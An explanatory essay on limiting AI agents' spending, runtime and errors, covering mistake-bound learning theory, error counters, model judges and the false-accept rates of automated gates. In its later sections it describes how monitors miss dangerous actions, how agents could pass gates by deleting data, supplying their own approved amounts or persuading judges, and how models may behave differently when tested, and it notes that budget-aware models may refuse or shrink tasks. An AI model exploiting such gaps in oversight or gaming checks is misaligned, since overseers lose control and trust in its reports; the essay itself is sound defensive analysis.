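Anthropic's task budgets are advisory. The server shows the model a countdown of the tokens left for the whole task so that it can plan its work and finish in an orderly way. Anthropic calls the budget a soft hint, and the model may exceed it to complete an action. The hard limit, max_tokens, applies to each request separately, so the harness must also cap the number of requests to bound the output of a whole run.

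The countdown doesn't measure the bill either. It leaves out the history that the harness resends with each request, but the provider still charges for that text, possibly at a reduced price. In an example from Anthropic, the countdown falls by 19,000 tokens over three requests, while the client sends about 20,800 input tokens and receives 15,000 output tokens, a total of about 35,800.

Advising agents about their budget can still save money. Ye and Tan had agents solve 70 programming problems with and without a contract. Agents with a contract saw their remaining budget and could make up to three rounds of revisions, while the others could make up to six. Agents with a contract used an average of 3,461 tokens, compared with 34,606 for the others. They succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a contract, but the difference was not statistically significant. The contract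 also enforced a cap of 50,000 tokens, which probably contributed little to the saving because these agents typically used far fewer. The experiment can't separate the effect of the visible budget from that of the limit on rounds.

Anthropic warns that a model told its budget may refuse a task, reduce the task's scope or stop early if the budget looks too small.

The session cap that Avilla demonstrates is enforced to within one request. It covers all sub-agents in the session and uses list prices, so a customer with a discount pays less than the recorded amount. However, it counts only model tokens, whereas the refund agent's 2-dollar limit also includes paid tools. At the cap, the session pauses with its files intact and continues if someone raises the cap. In the demonstration, Avilla raised the cap from 10 cents to 5 dollars, and the agent finished at 1.83 dollars. If a program raised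 the cap at every pause, the session would no longer have a fixed limit.

### A time limit with room for a handoff

Time is easier to limit than money, because the harness can read a clock during a call and stop waiting. A harness that checks the clock only between calls can exceed its limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their own software checked its time limit only before each attempt. One attempt with a limit of 120 seconds ran for over 300 seconds, until an unrelated default setting stopped it.

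The correction also revealed that most of the time limits were too short. Of the 69 loops in Bhardwaj and colleagues' catalogue, 65 allowed a total of 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, but half of the real agent turns they measured took more than 48 seconds. Nobody had noticed because the tests used a script that finished each attempt in 0.4 seconds. The researchers now allow 90 seconds per attempt.

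If a hard stop interrupts an agent before it has recorded its progress, the next run starts from the beginning, and a task that needs more than one run may never finish. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore divide the time limit W into W − r for work and a reserve r for a handoff, in which the agent writes down what it has done and what remains. The reserve must be less than half of W. With ten attempts and a 60-second reserve, W is 960 seconds, so work stops after 900 seconds and the handoff after 960.

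The reserve is part of W, so the handoff never extends the agent's time. If the handoff hangs or fails, the agent loses at most 60 seconds and the recorded outcome stays the same. The operator's kill switch stops the agent at once, without a handoff.

The limit W covers the agent but not the gate, which may still be checking the agent's last attempt when W runs out. The whole run therefore takes at most W plus the time limit for one gate check. The published software sets that limit to W as well, so the guaranteed maximum is 2W, or 32 minutes in the example. A shorter limit on the gate check would reduce this maximum.

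The refund agent can set aside money for a final summary, just as it kept two tool calls for the handover. The time limit also affects the money limit, because a provider may keep charging for a model call after the harness has stopped waiting for it. The harness should therefore keep the full amount reserved for that call until it receives the actual price.

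## Learning algorithms with a guaranteed maximum number of mistakes

Some learning algorithms are guaranteed to make no more than a fixed number of mistakes, even if they run forever and an opponent chooses the cases to cause as many mistakes as possible. A spending limit doesn't limit mistakes in this way, because the refund agent can make many inexpensive ones before its money runs out. If the agent never learns, it can repeat the same mistake with every customer, and only a forced stop limits the total.

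### The mistake-bound model

Nick Littlestone introduced the standard version of this problem, the mistake-bound model, in the late 1980s. Each round has three steps:

1. An adversary picks a case and shows it to the learner.
2. The learner predicts the answer.
3. The adversary reveals the true answer, and a wrong prediction counts as one mistake.

The adversary may choose each case based on everything the learner has done so far, but the true answers must all fit one rule, called a hypothesis, from a class the learner knows in advance. This assumption is called realizability. A learner has mistake bound M if it makes at most M mistakes on every sequence of cases that satisfies this assumption, whatever the sequence's length.

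Suppose the payment service approves refunds up to some limit and rejects larger ones. The limit is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,023, but the agent doesn't know which, so there are 1,024 hypotheses. If the agent predicts approval, it sends the request. If it predicts rejection, it passes the case to a human, who submits the request anyway, so the agent always learns whether the service approves it. Every rejected refund the agent requests is a mistake, so a bound on mistakes also bounds those rejections. The count covers all customers, so the agent's whole deployment is one run.

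### Halving the list of hypotheses

The halving algorithm keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far and predicts what most of them predict. When the prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining hypotheses were wrong too, and the algorithm drops them. If it starts with N hypotheses, at most N/2ᴹ remain after M mistakes. The true hypothesis always remains, so N/2ᴹ is at least 1, which means M is at most log₂ N. With 1,024 hypotheses, the algorithm makes at most 10 mistakes.

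The logarithm of the number of remaining hypotheses is a cost certificate like those for the order lookups. It starts at 10, falls by at least 1 with each mistake, and never rises or becomes negative.

No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 10 mistakes. The adversary first asks about a refund of 512 dollars, which half of the hypotheses would approve, and declares the learner's prediction wrong. This leaves 512 hypotheses, and the adversary can repeat the halving nine more times, forcing a mistake each time.

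As the number of hypotheses grows, the mistake bound rises much more slowly than the computation required. *Online Learnability* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) gives the example of all C++ functions that are 100 characters long, which a learner can learn with at most 500 mistakes. A list of 2⁵⁰⁰ programs, about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, would give the same bound, but the halving algorithm would have to run every program still on the list before each prediction.

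The bound also doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. If every customer in the first year asks for a few dollars back, the agent may make no mistakes that year and still make most of its ten later.

### The perceptron

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, can learn a rule from an infinite family, whereas the halving algorithm needs a finite list of rules. Each case is a list x of numbers, such as the amount, the age of the order and the number of earlier refunds. The true rule multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results, and outputs yes (y = +1) if the sum is positive and no (y = −1) if it is negative.

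The perceptron keeps a list of weights w, which starts at zero, and predicts the sign of the weighted sum w·x. It updates w only after a mistake, replacing it with w + yx.

The mistake bound needs two assumptions. Every x has length at most R, and some list of weights u of length 1 satisfies y(u·x) ≥ γ in every case. The number γ is called the margin, and it means that no case ever comes closer than γ to the boundary between yes and no. The proof compares two quantities after M mistakes:

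- Each mistake raises u·w by y(u·x), which is at least γ. So u·w is at least Mγ.
- Each mistake changes the squared length of w by 2y(w·x) + |x|². The first term is never positive, because the prediction was wrong, and the second is at most R². So |w|² is at most MR².

Since u has length 1, u·w can't exceed |w|. Therefore Mγ ≤ R√M, which gives M ≤ (R/γ)². With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes.

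*Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (2013) traces the perceptron's mistake bound to Albert Novikoff's work of 1962. The bound is the same whether a case consists of three numbers or a million, but it depends heavily on the margin γ. A margin of 0.01 raises it to 10,000 mistakes. A single future case closer to the boundary than γ invalidates the bound.

The limits on mistakes are much higher for neural networks. In *Online Learning of Neural Networks*, Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel (2025) studied learners whose target is an unknown network of units that each output only a sign. In the worst case, every learner makes a number of mistakes that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If every unit has margin γ, the number of mistakes is at most about log(Y)/γ⁴ᴸ⁺², where Y is the number of possible answers and L is the number of layers. For two layers and γ = 0.1, this bound is about ten billion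 times log(Y). It is not known whether the exponential growth with depth is necessary.

### The exact limit for a class of hypotheses

The adversary's plan is a tree. The first case is at the top, and each of the two possible answers leads to a next case. The plan works if, for every path through the tree, some hypothesis in the class gives all the answers along that path. If the plan works and every path contains d cases, the adversary can force d mistakes by declaring each prediction wrong and following the branch for the other answer. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the largest d for which such a tree exists, or infinity if there is no largest.

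Littlestone proved that a learner can always achieve this number. His Standard Optimal Algorithm, which *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) also describes, splits the remaining hypotheses by whether they answer yes or no on the current case, and predicts the answer of the group with the larger dimension. If the remaining hypotheses have dimension d, the two groups can't both have dimension d, because placing their trees under the current case would give a tree of depth d + 1. A wrong prediction therefore leaves a group of dimension d − 1 or less. So the dimension is also a certificate that limits the number of mistakes, and no learner that makes no random choices can guarantee a lower limit.

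A learner that makes random choices can make fewer mistakes on average. *Private Online Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) puts the best expected number of mistakes between half the Littlestone dimension and the full dimension. For the unknown payment limit, that is between 5 and 10. A bound that holds on every run still has to use the deterministic figure, which is the full Littlestone dimension.

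Researchers know the exact dimension of only a few natural classes. Daga and Ramu (2026) worked it out for intervals in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* and checked the formulas in Lean. If the payment service also has an unknown minimum, so that it approves only amounts in some range between 1 and 1,023 dollars, the exact maximum is 18 mistakes. The obvious strategy of waiting for the first approval and then searching for each end of the range separately isn't always optimal. With seven possible amounts, an adversary can force it into five mistakes, while an optimal learner makes at most four.

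### Easy to learn from samples, impossible to bound

Suppose the payment limit can be any real number between 0 and 1, in thousands of dollars. The adversary asks about 0.5, declares the prediction wrong, and then asks about the midpoint of the remaining range. It can repeat this forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite and no algorithm can guarantee a maximum number of mistakes.

The same class is easy to learn from random samples. Its VC dimension, a standard measure of how many random examples a class requires, is 1. Suppose the learner sets its estimate anywhere between the largest approved amount and the smallest rejected one. After n random cases, it can be wrong about the next one only if that case falls in this gap. The new case would then be the closest to the true limit on its side among all n + 1 cases, which has probability at most 2/(n + 1). After 999 cases, the probability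 of a mistake on the next case is at most 0.2 percent, and the expected number of mistakes in the first million cases is below 29.

A developer who tested this learner on random customers would see almost no errors, but an adversary who kept asking about amounts near the limit could make it fail every time.

The bound holds again for amounts of money, because money has a smallest unit. If the limit is a whole number of cents below 1,024 dollars, there are 102,400 hypotheses and the agent makes at most 16 mistakes.

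### When no hypothesis is perfect

The payment service might also use a fraud score that the agent can't see. It could then approve a refund of 100 dollars today and reject one for the same amount tomorrow. No fixed limit fits both answers, so the halving algorithm eventually drops every hypothesis and can no longer predict by majority vote.

The number of mistakes still has a fixed bound if the best hypothesis is guaranteed to be wrong at most k times. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) characterises the optimal expected number of mistakes in this setting. A simple deterministic method gives each of N hypotheses a weight of 1, predicts with the weighted majority, and halves the weight of every hypothesis that was wrong. Each mistake the method makes removes at least a quarter of the total weight, while the best hypothesis keeps a weight of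 at least 2⁻ᵏ. After M mistakes, therefore, 2⁻ᵏ ≤ N(3/4)ᴹ, which gives M ≤ 2.41(k + log₂ N). With 1,024 hypotheses and k = 5, the method makes at most 36 mistakes. As with the robot's camera errors, k = 5 is an assumption that the proof can't verify.

If the answers can be arbitrary, the total number of mistakes has no limit, because an adversary can contradict every prediction of a deterministic learner, which then makes T mistakes in T rounds. Learning theorists therefore bound the regret, which is the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number the best single hypothesis would have made on the same cases.

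Even low regret requires random choices, as Thomas Cover showed in 1965. If the only two hypotheses are "always yes" and "always no", one of them is right at least half the time, so a deterministic learner that is always wrong has a regret of at least T/2. For learners that randomise, *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) proves that the best achievable regret grows like √(dT), where d is the Littlestone dimension.

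If d = 10 and the best hypothesis is wrong on 1 percent of a million cases, it makes 10,000 mistakes. The learner makes about 3,200 more on average, leaving out the constant factor. Its error rate approaches that of the best hypothesis, but the number of mistakes keeps growing, so a regret bound doesn't help an operator who wants at most 3 rejected refunds.

### Learners that may say "I don't know"

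A learner can avoid mistakes by declining to answer. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines the KWIK framework, in which every answer must be accurate but the learner may say "I don't know" a limited number of times. Each time it does, it learns the true answer.

With a finite list of N hypotheses and reliable answers, the learner predicts only when all remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise it asks, and the answer removes at least one hypothesis. It therefore never makes a mistake and asks at most N − 1 questions. For the payment limit, that maximum is 1,023 questions. The learner reaches it if the true limit is 1,023 dollars and customers request 1 dollar, then 2, and so on up to 1,023, because each answer removes only one hypothesis.

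Allowing even one mistake eliminates most of the questions. The agent can follow the majority of the remaining hypotheses when at most 32 disagree, and ask a human otherwise. Each question removes at least 33 hypotheses, so the agent asks at most 31 before its first mistake. A wrong guess leaves at most 32 hypotheses, and 31 more questions are enough to identify the right one. If three mistakes are allowed, the agent can use the same method with successive cut-offs of 204, 40 and 7.

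| Mistakes allowed | Questions needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 62 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 10 | 0 |

For some classes, a learner can avoid all mistakes only by asking an impractical number of questions. Suppose the service approves a refund only if certain conditions hold, and the agent doesn't know which of 40 possible conditions matter. A learner that is allowed to guess makes at most 41 mistakes, but Li and colleagues show that one that isn't allowed to guess can need on the order of 2²⁰ questions, about a million.

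Noise also weakens the guarantee. The method uses 1,060 questions to estimate the probability that the service approves a certain kind of refund, and the estimate still has up to a 1 percent chance of being off by more than 0.05.

### Imitating a person and asking when unsure

People don't always act the same way in the same situation, so a learner that imitates a person (the demonstrator) can't rule out a model of that person after one surprising action. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) instead give each model in a possibly infinite list a starting weight, which the learner updates as it watches the demonstrator act.

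At every step, the imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the models with the most weight assigns to it. Suppose one of these models predicts a refund with probability 0.7 and a handover with probability 0.3, and the other predicts each with probability 0.5. The imitator then issues a refund with probability 0.5, hands over with probability 0.3, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.2.

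The theorems assume that one of the models is exactly right. The sum over all steps of the cubed probability of asking then has a finite expected value, so the probability of asking shrinks toward zero, though the imitator may still ask infinitely often. An event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator acting stays unlikely with the imitator acting, provided the environment responds to both in the same way. Unlike most earlier theory, the proof doesn't need an environment that restarts after a failure.

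The limits in the theorems are far too large to be useful in practice. In a simulated travel agency with 531,441 models, the imitator asked roughly 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 trials. If all models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubed probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 anyway, so the theorem doesn't explain why the imitator needed so few questions.

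### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A guarantee of at most ten mistakes is of little use if the first one is fatal. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) measure an agent by its chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe, and compare this with the same chance for a mentor the agent can ask for help.

Their first result is that, without further assumptions about the mentor, any agent that asks the mentor for help in only a vanishing share of steps can face an environment where it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. The environment in the proof has many separate regions, and the right action in one gives no information about the right action in the others, so an agent that seldom asks has to guess in most of them.

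The second result is positive but needs two assumptions. The mentor's policy must come from a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, for example one with finite Littlestone dimension. An action that the mentor recommends in one situation must also be nearly as safe in similar situations. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but asks for help whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm proposes. The algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule confines them to familiar situations, where each adds little risk. As T grows, the agent's expected extra risk and its rate of asking for help both go to zero.

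Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where their actions have permanent effects. If n numbers describe a situation and the agent runs for T steps, the number of questions it asks grows like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), and the extra risk shrinks like T to the power −1/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent with n = 10 would ask about 530,000 questions in a million steps, and the risk factor would fall to a tenth only after 10²² steps. The method also needs a perfect way to recognise unfamiliar situations, which nobody has, and Plaut and colleagues concede that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

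### Frozen weights and missing feedback

These theorems don't apply to the language model inside a typical deployed agent. Its weights stay fixed while it works, so a mistake with one customer doesn't change how the model handles the next. The harness can add past mistakes to the model's context, which may help, but no theorem guarantees that the model will then rule out the hypotheses that led to them.

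Feedback is also often missing, for example when the service pays a refund that the agent should have denied. If no human submits the requests that the agent held back, the agent never learns that it was too cautious.

A language model's "I don't know" can't replace the KWIK rule. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best models misjudged their own competence in more than one in five cases. The paper's training method aims to improve this self-knowledge, but a KWIK learner has to be right every time it chooses to answer.

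The harness can run a learning algorithm itself. For the payment limit, it could store the 1,024 hypotheses, update them after every reply from the service, and pass to a human any refund that most of them predict the service will reject. The bound of ten mistakes then holds whatever the model proposes, because the proof lets an adversary choose the cases. The bound does require the service to follow a fixed limit. For most of an agent's tasks, such as interpreting a complaint, nobody can write a list of hypotheses that is sure to contain the right one.

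### Recent theory for text generators

Two papers from 2026 apply mistake bounds to programs that generate text, although both study learners that update after every round.

*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) studies a learner that must predict the last of M tokens produced one at a time by an unknown rule. If the learner sees only the correct last token after each prediction, its number of mistakes can grow with the logarithm of M. If it sees all M correct tokens, it makes at most d mistakes whatever M is, where d is the Littlestone dimension of the class of next-token rules. The bound holds because the learner can find the first token where its own text went wrong. Every token before that was correct, so this is an ordinary next-token mistake, and the learner can make at most d of those. Longer chains of reasoning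 therefore needn't cause more mistakes, provided someone supplies the correct chain after each round.

*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) gives an algorithm that needs less feedback. The algorithm has to generate new valid items from an unknown language, which is one of N known sets. After each attempt it sees a new valid example but isn't told whether its own item was valid. It starts by giving every language a weight of 1, and each time it outputs the unseen item for which the languages containing it have the most total weight. When the example arrives, it drops the languages that don't contain the example and doubles the weight of those that contain the example but not its own item. This choice of item ensures that the total weight never rises above N. The true language's weight doubles with every mistake and can't exceed that total, so the algorithm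 makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or 10 for 1,024 languages.

The method also works for an infinite list, where the number of mistakes grows with the logarithm of the true language's position in the list. But the last mistake may then come later than with algorithms designed to stop making mistakes early. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable, because any algorithm that matches those algorithms' guarantees on when the last mistake comes must sometimes make a number of mistakes proportional to the position.

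## Stopping an agent after a fixed number of detected errors

A language model with frozen weights can repeat the same mistake with every customer, which a mistake-bounded learner can't. The harness can still limit the total number of errors by counting them and halting the agent when the count reaches a fixed number. How well this works depends on how reliably the harness detects errors.

### Visible and hidden errors

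An error is visible if it breaks a rule that the harness can check against its own records. For example, if the refund agent sends a refund without an approval on file, a short program can detect the error without asking a model. Errors that take judgement to recognise are called hidden. A refund may have a valid approval and still be wrong, for example because the customer was complaining about a different order.

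*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for irreversible actions, such as payments and deletions, by agents that work through many tasks unattended. The paper's harness, LoopHarness, accepts an action as authorized only if its records show that the agent held a valid permission token, the action was within the declared scope, the request came from a source with the authority to make it, and the operator's instructions for the task covered it. An unauthorized action is visible if it fails any of these checks and hidden if it passes all four, in which case the operator's written policy allows it although the operator didn't want it.

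Better detection rules can catch errors that would otherwise be missed. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within set boundaries when crossing them would help them reach a goal. Its mechanical check looked for a secret string in the agent's final answer. A model judge found violations in 331 runs that this check had missed. In 46 of those runs, the string appeared in a tool's output, where a simple search would have found it, but the other 285 still needed a judge.

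### A fixed limit on visible errors

Suppose the harness adds one to a counter for every visible error and halts the agent if a check finds the counter at B or more. At most m actions can happen between two checks. At the last check that let the agent continue, the counter was at most B − 1. Even if all the actions before the next check are errors, the total never exceeds

B + m − 1.

With B = 3 and m = 2, the agent makes at most 4 visible errors. It reaches 4 if a check finds two errors and the next two actions are also errors. The limit holds whatever the model does. Wu and colleagues point out that it would hold even if the model reviewing the agent's work colluded with the agent, because neither the rule nor the counter uses any model's output.

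If the harness can detect an error before the action runs, it can block the action. It needs the counter for errors it can detect only afterwards, such as refund requests that the payment service rejects. If the harness checks after every request, m is 1, so setting B = 3 enforces the operator's limit of three rejections exactly.

If sub-agents send requests in parallel, several rejections can arrive before the next check and push the total past 3. As with money, the harness can prevent this by counting every open request as a possible rejection. It then allows a new request only if recorded rejections plus open requests total less than 3. This keeps rejections to at most 3, but it also limits how many requests the agents can send at once.

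### Why the counter must outlast the task

Wu and colleagues report that every per-task safeguard they know of resets its record of risk when the task ends. If the error counter also reset, an agent with B = 3 could make two visible errors in every task, or 2,000 over a thousand tasks, without being halted.

Small failure rates also add up over many tasks. If a safeguard fails on 5 percent of tasks, independently each time, the chance of at least one failure exceeds one half after 14 tasks (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). Wu and colleagues acknowledge that independence is often unrealistic, because a fixed rule gives the same answer to the same request every time. In one of their tests, a safeguard that resets had failed in 2.9 percent of runs after 5 tasks, 6.2 percent after 10, and still 6.2 percent after 20.

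A counter of *consecutive* errors has a similar weakness. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a checker that limits immediate retries in robot control programs. If the robot does something else after each failure, the counter returns to zero, and the checker never reports a problem, no matter how many times the robot repeats this loop.

A risk score that fades with time doesn't limit the total either. Suppose an error sets the score to 0.8, the score falls by 30 percent per round, and the harness blocks risky actions while the score is at least 0.5. After two rounds the score is 0.39, and the agent can take risky actions again.

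Like a step counter, the error counter has to survive restarts. LoopHarness saves it once per round with a cryptographic tag that the agent can't forge, and restoring an older copy of the agent's memory doesn't restore the older count. A crash mid-round could still erase the latest errors from the count, so a safer harness would record each request before sending it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses a counter of this kind. In its "auto mode", a second model, the classifier, reviews risky actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, auto mode pauses after the classifier has blocked 3 actions in a row or 20 in total, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The total accumulates over the session but resets when it reaches 20, so a long session can contain any number of blocked actions. In non-interactive runs, where there is no user to ask,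 Claude Code refuses the action and keeps working. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, says such runs end instead.

### An average limit on hidden errors

To catch hidden errors, the harness needs a judge, usually another model. Suppose the judge reviews the agent's work in rounds of at most m actions and halts the agent when it detects an error. Suppose also that it catches each round containing a hidden error with probability at least δ, whatever happened before.

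The calculation is then the same as for the retry loop. On average, the agent has at most 1/δ rounds with hidden errors, including the one in which the judge catches it. Each round contains at most m errors, so the expected number of hidden errors is at most m/δ. With m = 2 and δ = 0.5, this limit is 4.

Individual runs can exceed this limit, unlike the limit on visible errors. With the same numbers, the agent makes ten or more hidden errors if the judge misses four bad rounds in a row and a fifth bad round follows, which can happen with probability up to 1/16. Adding the two limits gives an average of at most 8 errors, visible and hidden combined, however many tasks the agent works on.

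Wu and colleagues tested LoopHarness in 1,000 simulated attacks. The attacks succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 88.4 to 97.6 percent against the simpler defences. In matching runs without an attack, the agent completed 96.9 percent of the target tasks. However, the experiment didn't measure δ and used only one choice of models. Each type of attack also targeted a rule that LoopHarness was built to enforce.

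### What a clean test record proves

The value of δ has to come from tests, because nobody can prove a useful value from the judge's weights. The same is true of a gate's false-accept rate, the share of bad work that the gate accepts.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate with 95 percent confidence. If the true rate were above this limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5 percent. The limit is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

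| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

Ten clean trials therefore can't rule out an agent that fails a quarter of the time. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) makes this point about a rule that gives agents more freedom after ten approvals. The last row comes from *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a clean record is weak evidence about rare failures. An agent that fails 0.1 percent of the time is 77 percent as likely to pass 520 tests in a row as one that fails half as often, so a clean record of that length barely helps to tell the two apart.

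When some tests fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the corresponding limit, which is the failure rate at which so few failures would have a probability of only 5 percent. One failure in 299 tests, for example, raises the limit from 1 to about 1.6 percent. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses this method for agents trained by reinforcement learning. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) notes that the textbook formula based on the normal distribution is unsuitable here because it becomes unreliable near zero. With no failures, it gives an interval of zero width, which would wrongly imply that the tests had proved failures never happen.

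Finding a useful value of δ takes far fewer tests. If a judge catches all ten errors in a small test, δ is at least 0.74 with 95 percent confidence, and for m = 2 the average number of hidden errors is at most 2.7. The judge doesn't have to be excellent, but δ has to hold for the errors the agent actually makes.

### Tests that differ from deployment

Anthropic has published several measurements of the Claude Code classifier. The first two rows come from its engineering post and the others from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026):

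| Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a study | 11% |
| Attacks designed to fool the classifier, before improvements | 12% |
| The same type of attack, after improvements | 7% |

The classifier changed over time, which may explain some of the differences. But the first two rows are for the same version, and its miss rate is three times as high on the real actions. There were only 52 real actions, so the 95 percent interval for that rate runs from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic warns against taking the 7 percent as the miss rate on real traffic.

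δ can also fall during a run. In the study with planted commands, human testers caught 13.6 percent of them. Their detection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An operator who relied on such a reviewer and assumed δ = 0.17 would expect an average of at most about 6m hidden errors, but at δ = 0.05 the average could be as high as 20m.

A judge with a high average catch rate can still miss one type of error every time. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of 20 types of error, and the judge always catches 19 of them and never catches the other. The judge scores 95 percent, but the error limit will never stop an agent that makes only the type of error the judge misses. The 4/δ theorem for models that work with a verifier has the same weakness.

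Wu and colleagues tested their defence for weak spots by varying evasion attempts in 18 ways. In the worst case, the defence stopped 51 percent of attempts, or 39 percent when the agent's own model acted as the judge. They don't present either figure as an estimate of δ, because the tests included other kinds of attempts and a finite set can't cover every possible history.

Earlier oversight can also distort the record. If a human reviewer rejected all the bad actions, a clean run is evidence of the reviewer's skill, not of how the agent would behave alone. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Kaur notes that all the results then depend on one decision by the model, so more tests of the same type have limited value.

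### From no false accepts to 23 percent

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often the gates in their catalogue accept bad work. They took finished work that a gate had accepted, damaged it, and ran the gate again. They decided in advance which types of damage made the work count as bad, so the gate's output couldn't influence the label.

Simple alterations, such as emptying a file or replacing its text with filler, produced 171 damaged pieces of work. Five AI agents that knew the purpose of each task but couldn't see the gate's code produced another 38. The gates accepted none of these 209 pieces, so the 95 percent interval for the acceptance rate has an upper end of 1.8 percent.

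But the same alterations had earlier exposed 47 defects in the gates, which the researchers had already fixed, so the result showed mainly that these alterations could expose no more defects. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore left the gates unchanged and tried a new family of alterations, which kept the structure of the work and removed its content. Documents kept their headings but lost their text, data files kept every required field but the fields were empty, and programs kept their functions but the functions did nothing.

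The gates accepted 14 of 60 such pieces, or 23.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 14.4 to 35.4 percent. The raw count was 21 of 67, but seven pieces were wrongly labelled and were excluded. One task, for instance, required tests without fixed waiting times, and removing the content had also removed the waiting times.

The two results are consistent because they describe different sets of alterations. Neither gives the false-accept rate for the bad work that agents produce in practice.

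The false-accept rate also depends on which tests are counted. An earlier measurement excluded 84 of 233 altered pieces because their result was "the gate could not run." The rate looked perfect because the difficult cases were missing.

Retries make a weak gate worse because each time an agent submits bad work, the gate has another chance to accept it. If the attempts were independent, the probability of accepting bad work at least once in ten attempts would be 17 percent with a false-accept rate of 1.8 percent, and 93 percent with a rate of 23.3 percent.

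### Gates that pass missing work

Many of the faulty gates accepted work that hadn't been done. In one task, the agent had to repair a set of accounts, and the gate checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty file passes both tests because its debits and credits are both zero and it has no transactions to categorize, so an agent could finish the task in one attempt by deleting the accounts. The prompt prohibited deleting rows, but the gate didn't check for deletions.

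Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It searched the document for citations to publications on a reference list and checked only those. If an invented citation named a publication that wasn't on the list, the search missed it and the document passed.

Such defects are easy to overlook because each line of the gate is correct. The remedy is to check first that the work exists and is complete. Bhardwaj and colleagues fixed the accounting gate by storing the identifiers of the original transactions and requiring them all to be present at the end.

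### Gates that trust the agent

A gate can also fail if the agent supplies the value the gate checks against. Suppose a gate accepts a refund if it is no larger than the approved amount, but reads the approved amount from the agent's request. The agent can then get any refund accepted by writing a large enough approved amount in its request. The gate should read the approved amount from the order database instead.

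Bhardwaj and colleagues found three faults of this kind in their own system when two AI agents audited its code. One rule required every "pass" verdict to include an explanation. To check whether the explanation was empty, the software called a function of the explanation object itself, so whoever wrote that object could make the function return "looks-fine". The altered files could not have revealed this fault, because they changed only the agent's work and the fault was in the software that reads it.

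An error counter has the same weakness if it relies on the agent to report its errors. The B + m − 1 limit holds only if the counter uses records that the harness itself writes.

### Requiring both a fixed rule and a judge

Some requirements are too vague for a fixed rule to check, so an operator may want to add a model judge. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding one can't raise the false-accept rate if the harness accepts work only when both the rule and the judge accept it, because any bad work that passes both would also have passed the rule alone.

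The proof holds even if the judge is unreliable. Both the rule and the judge must accept, so if the agent persuades the judge to accept everything, the combination is still exactly as strict as the rule alone. If either approval were enough, the agent would only have to persuade the judge. The researchers' software therefore combines gates only by requiring all of them to accept.

The judge helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the rule. If each accepts 20 percent of bad work, the combination may accept between 0 and 20 percent. It accepts 4 percent if their mistakes are independent, which is doubtful when the same model wrote the rule and acts as the judge. Anthropic makes its classifier harder to persuade by showing it only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs.

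Adding a judge can only raise the false-*reject* rate, the share of good work that the gate turns away. If the judge rejects a good first attempt in a loop with retries, the agent tries again, and the gate may then accept a bad second attempt. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares gates on a fixed set of work.

### The cost of false alarms

A harness that halts at the first alarm will also halt agents that have done nothing wrong. The Claude Code classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions. If these errors were independent, halting at the first block would end a third of sessions with 100 harmless actions. Anthropic therefore lets the agent continue after a block and look for a safer approach.

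Pausing an agent after 20 blocks instead of one lets more dangerous actions through but reduces pauses caused by false alarms. If the classifier has a 17 percent chance of missing each dangerous action, an agent that kept trying them would get an average of 0.2 past it before the first block and about 4 before the twentieth. An agent taking only harmless actions would take an average of 5,000 before false alarms triggered the pause, compared with 250 if one block were enough.

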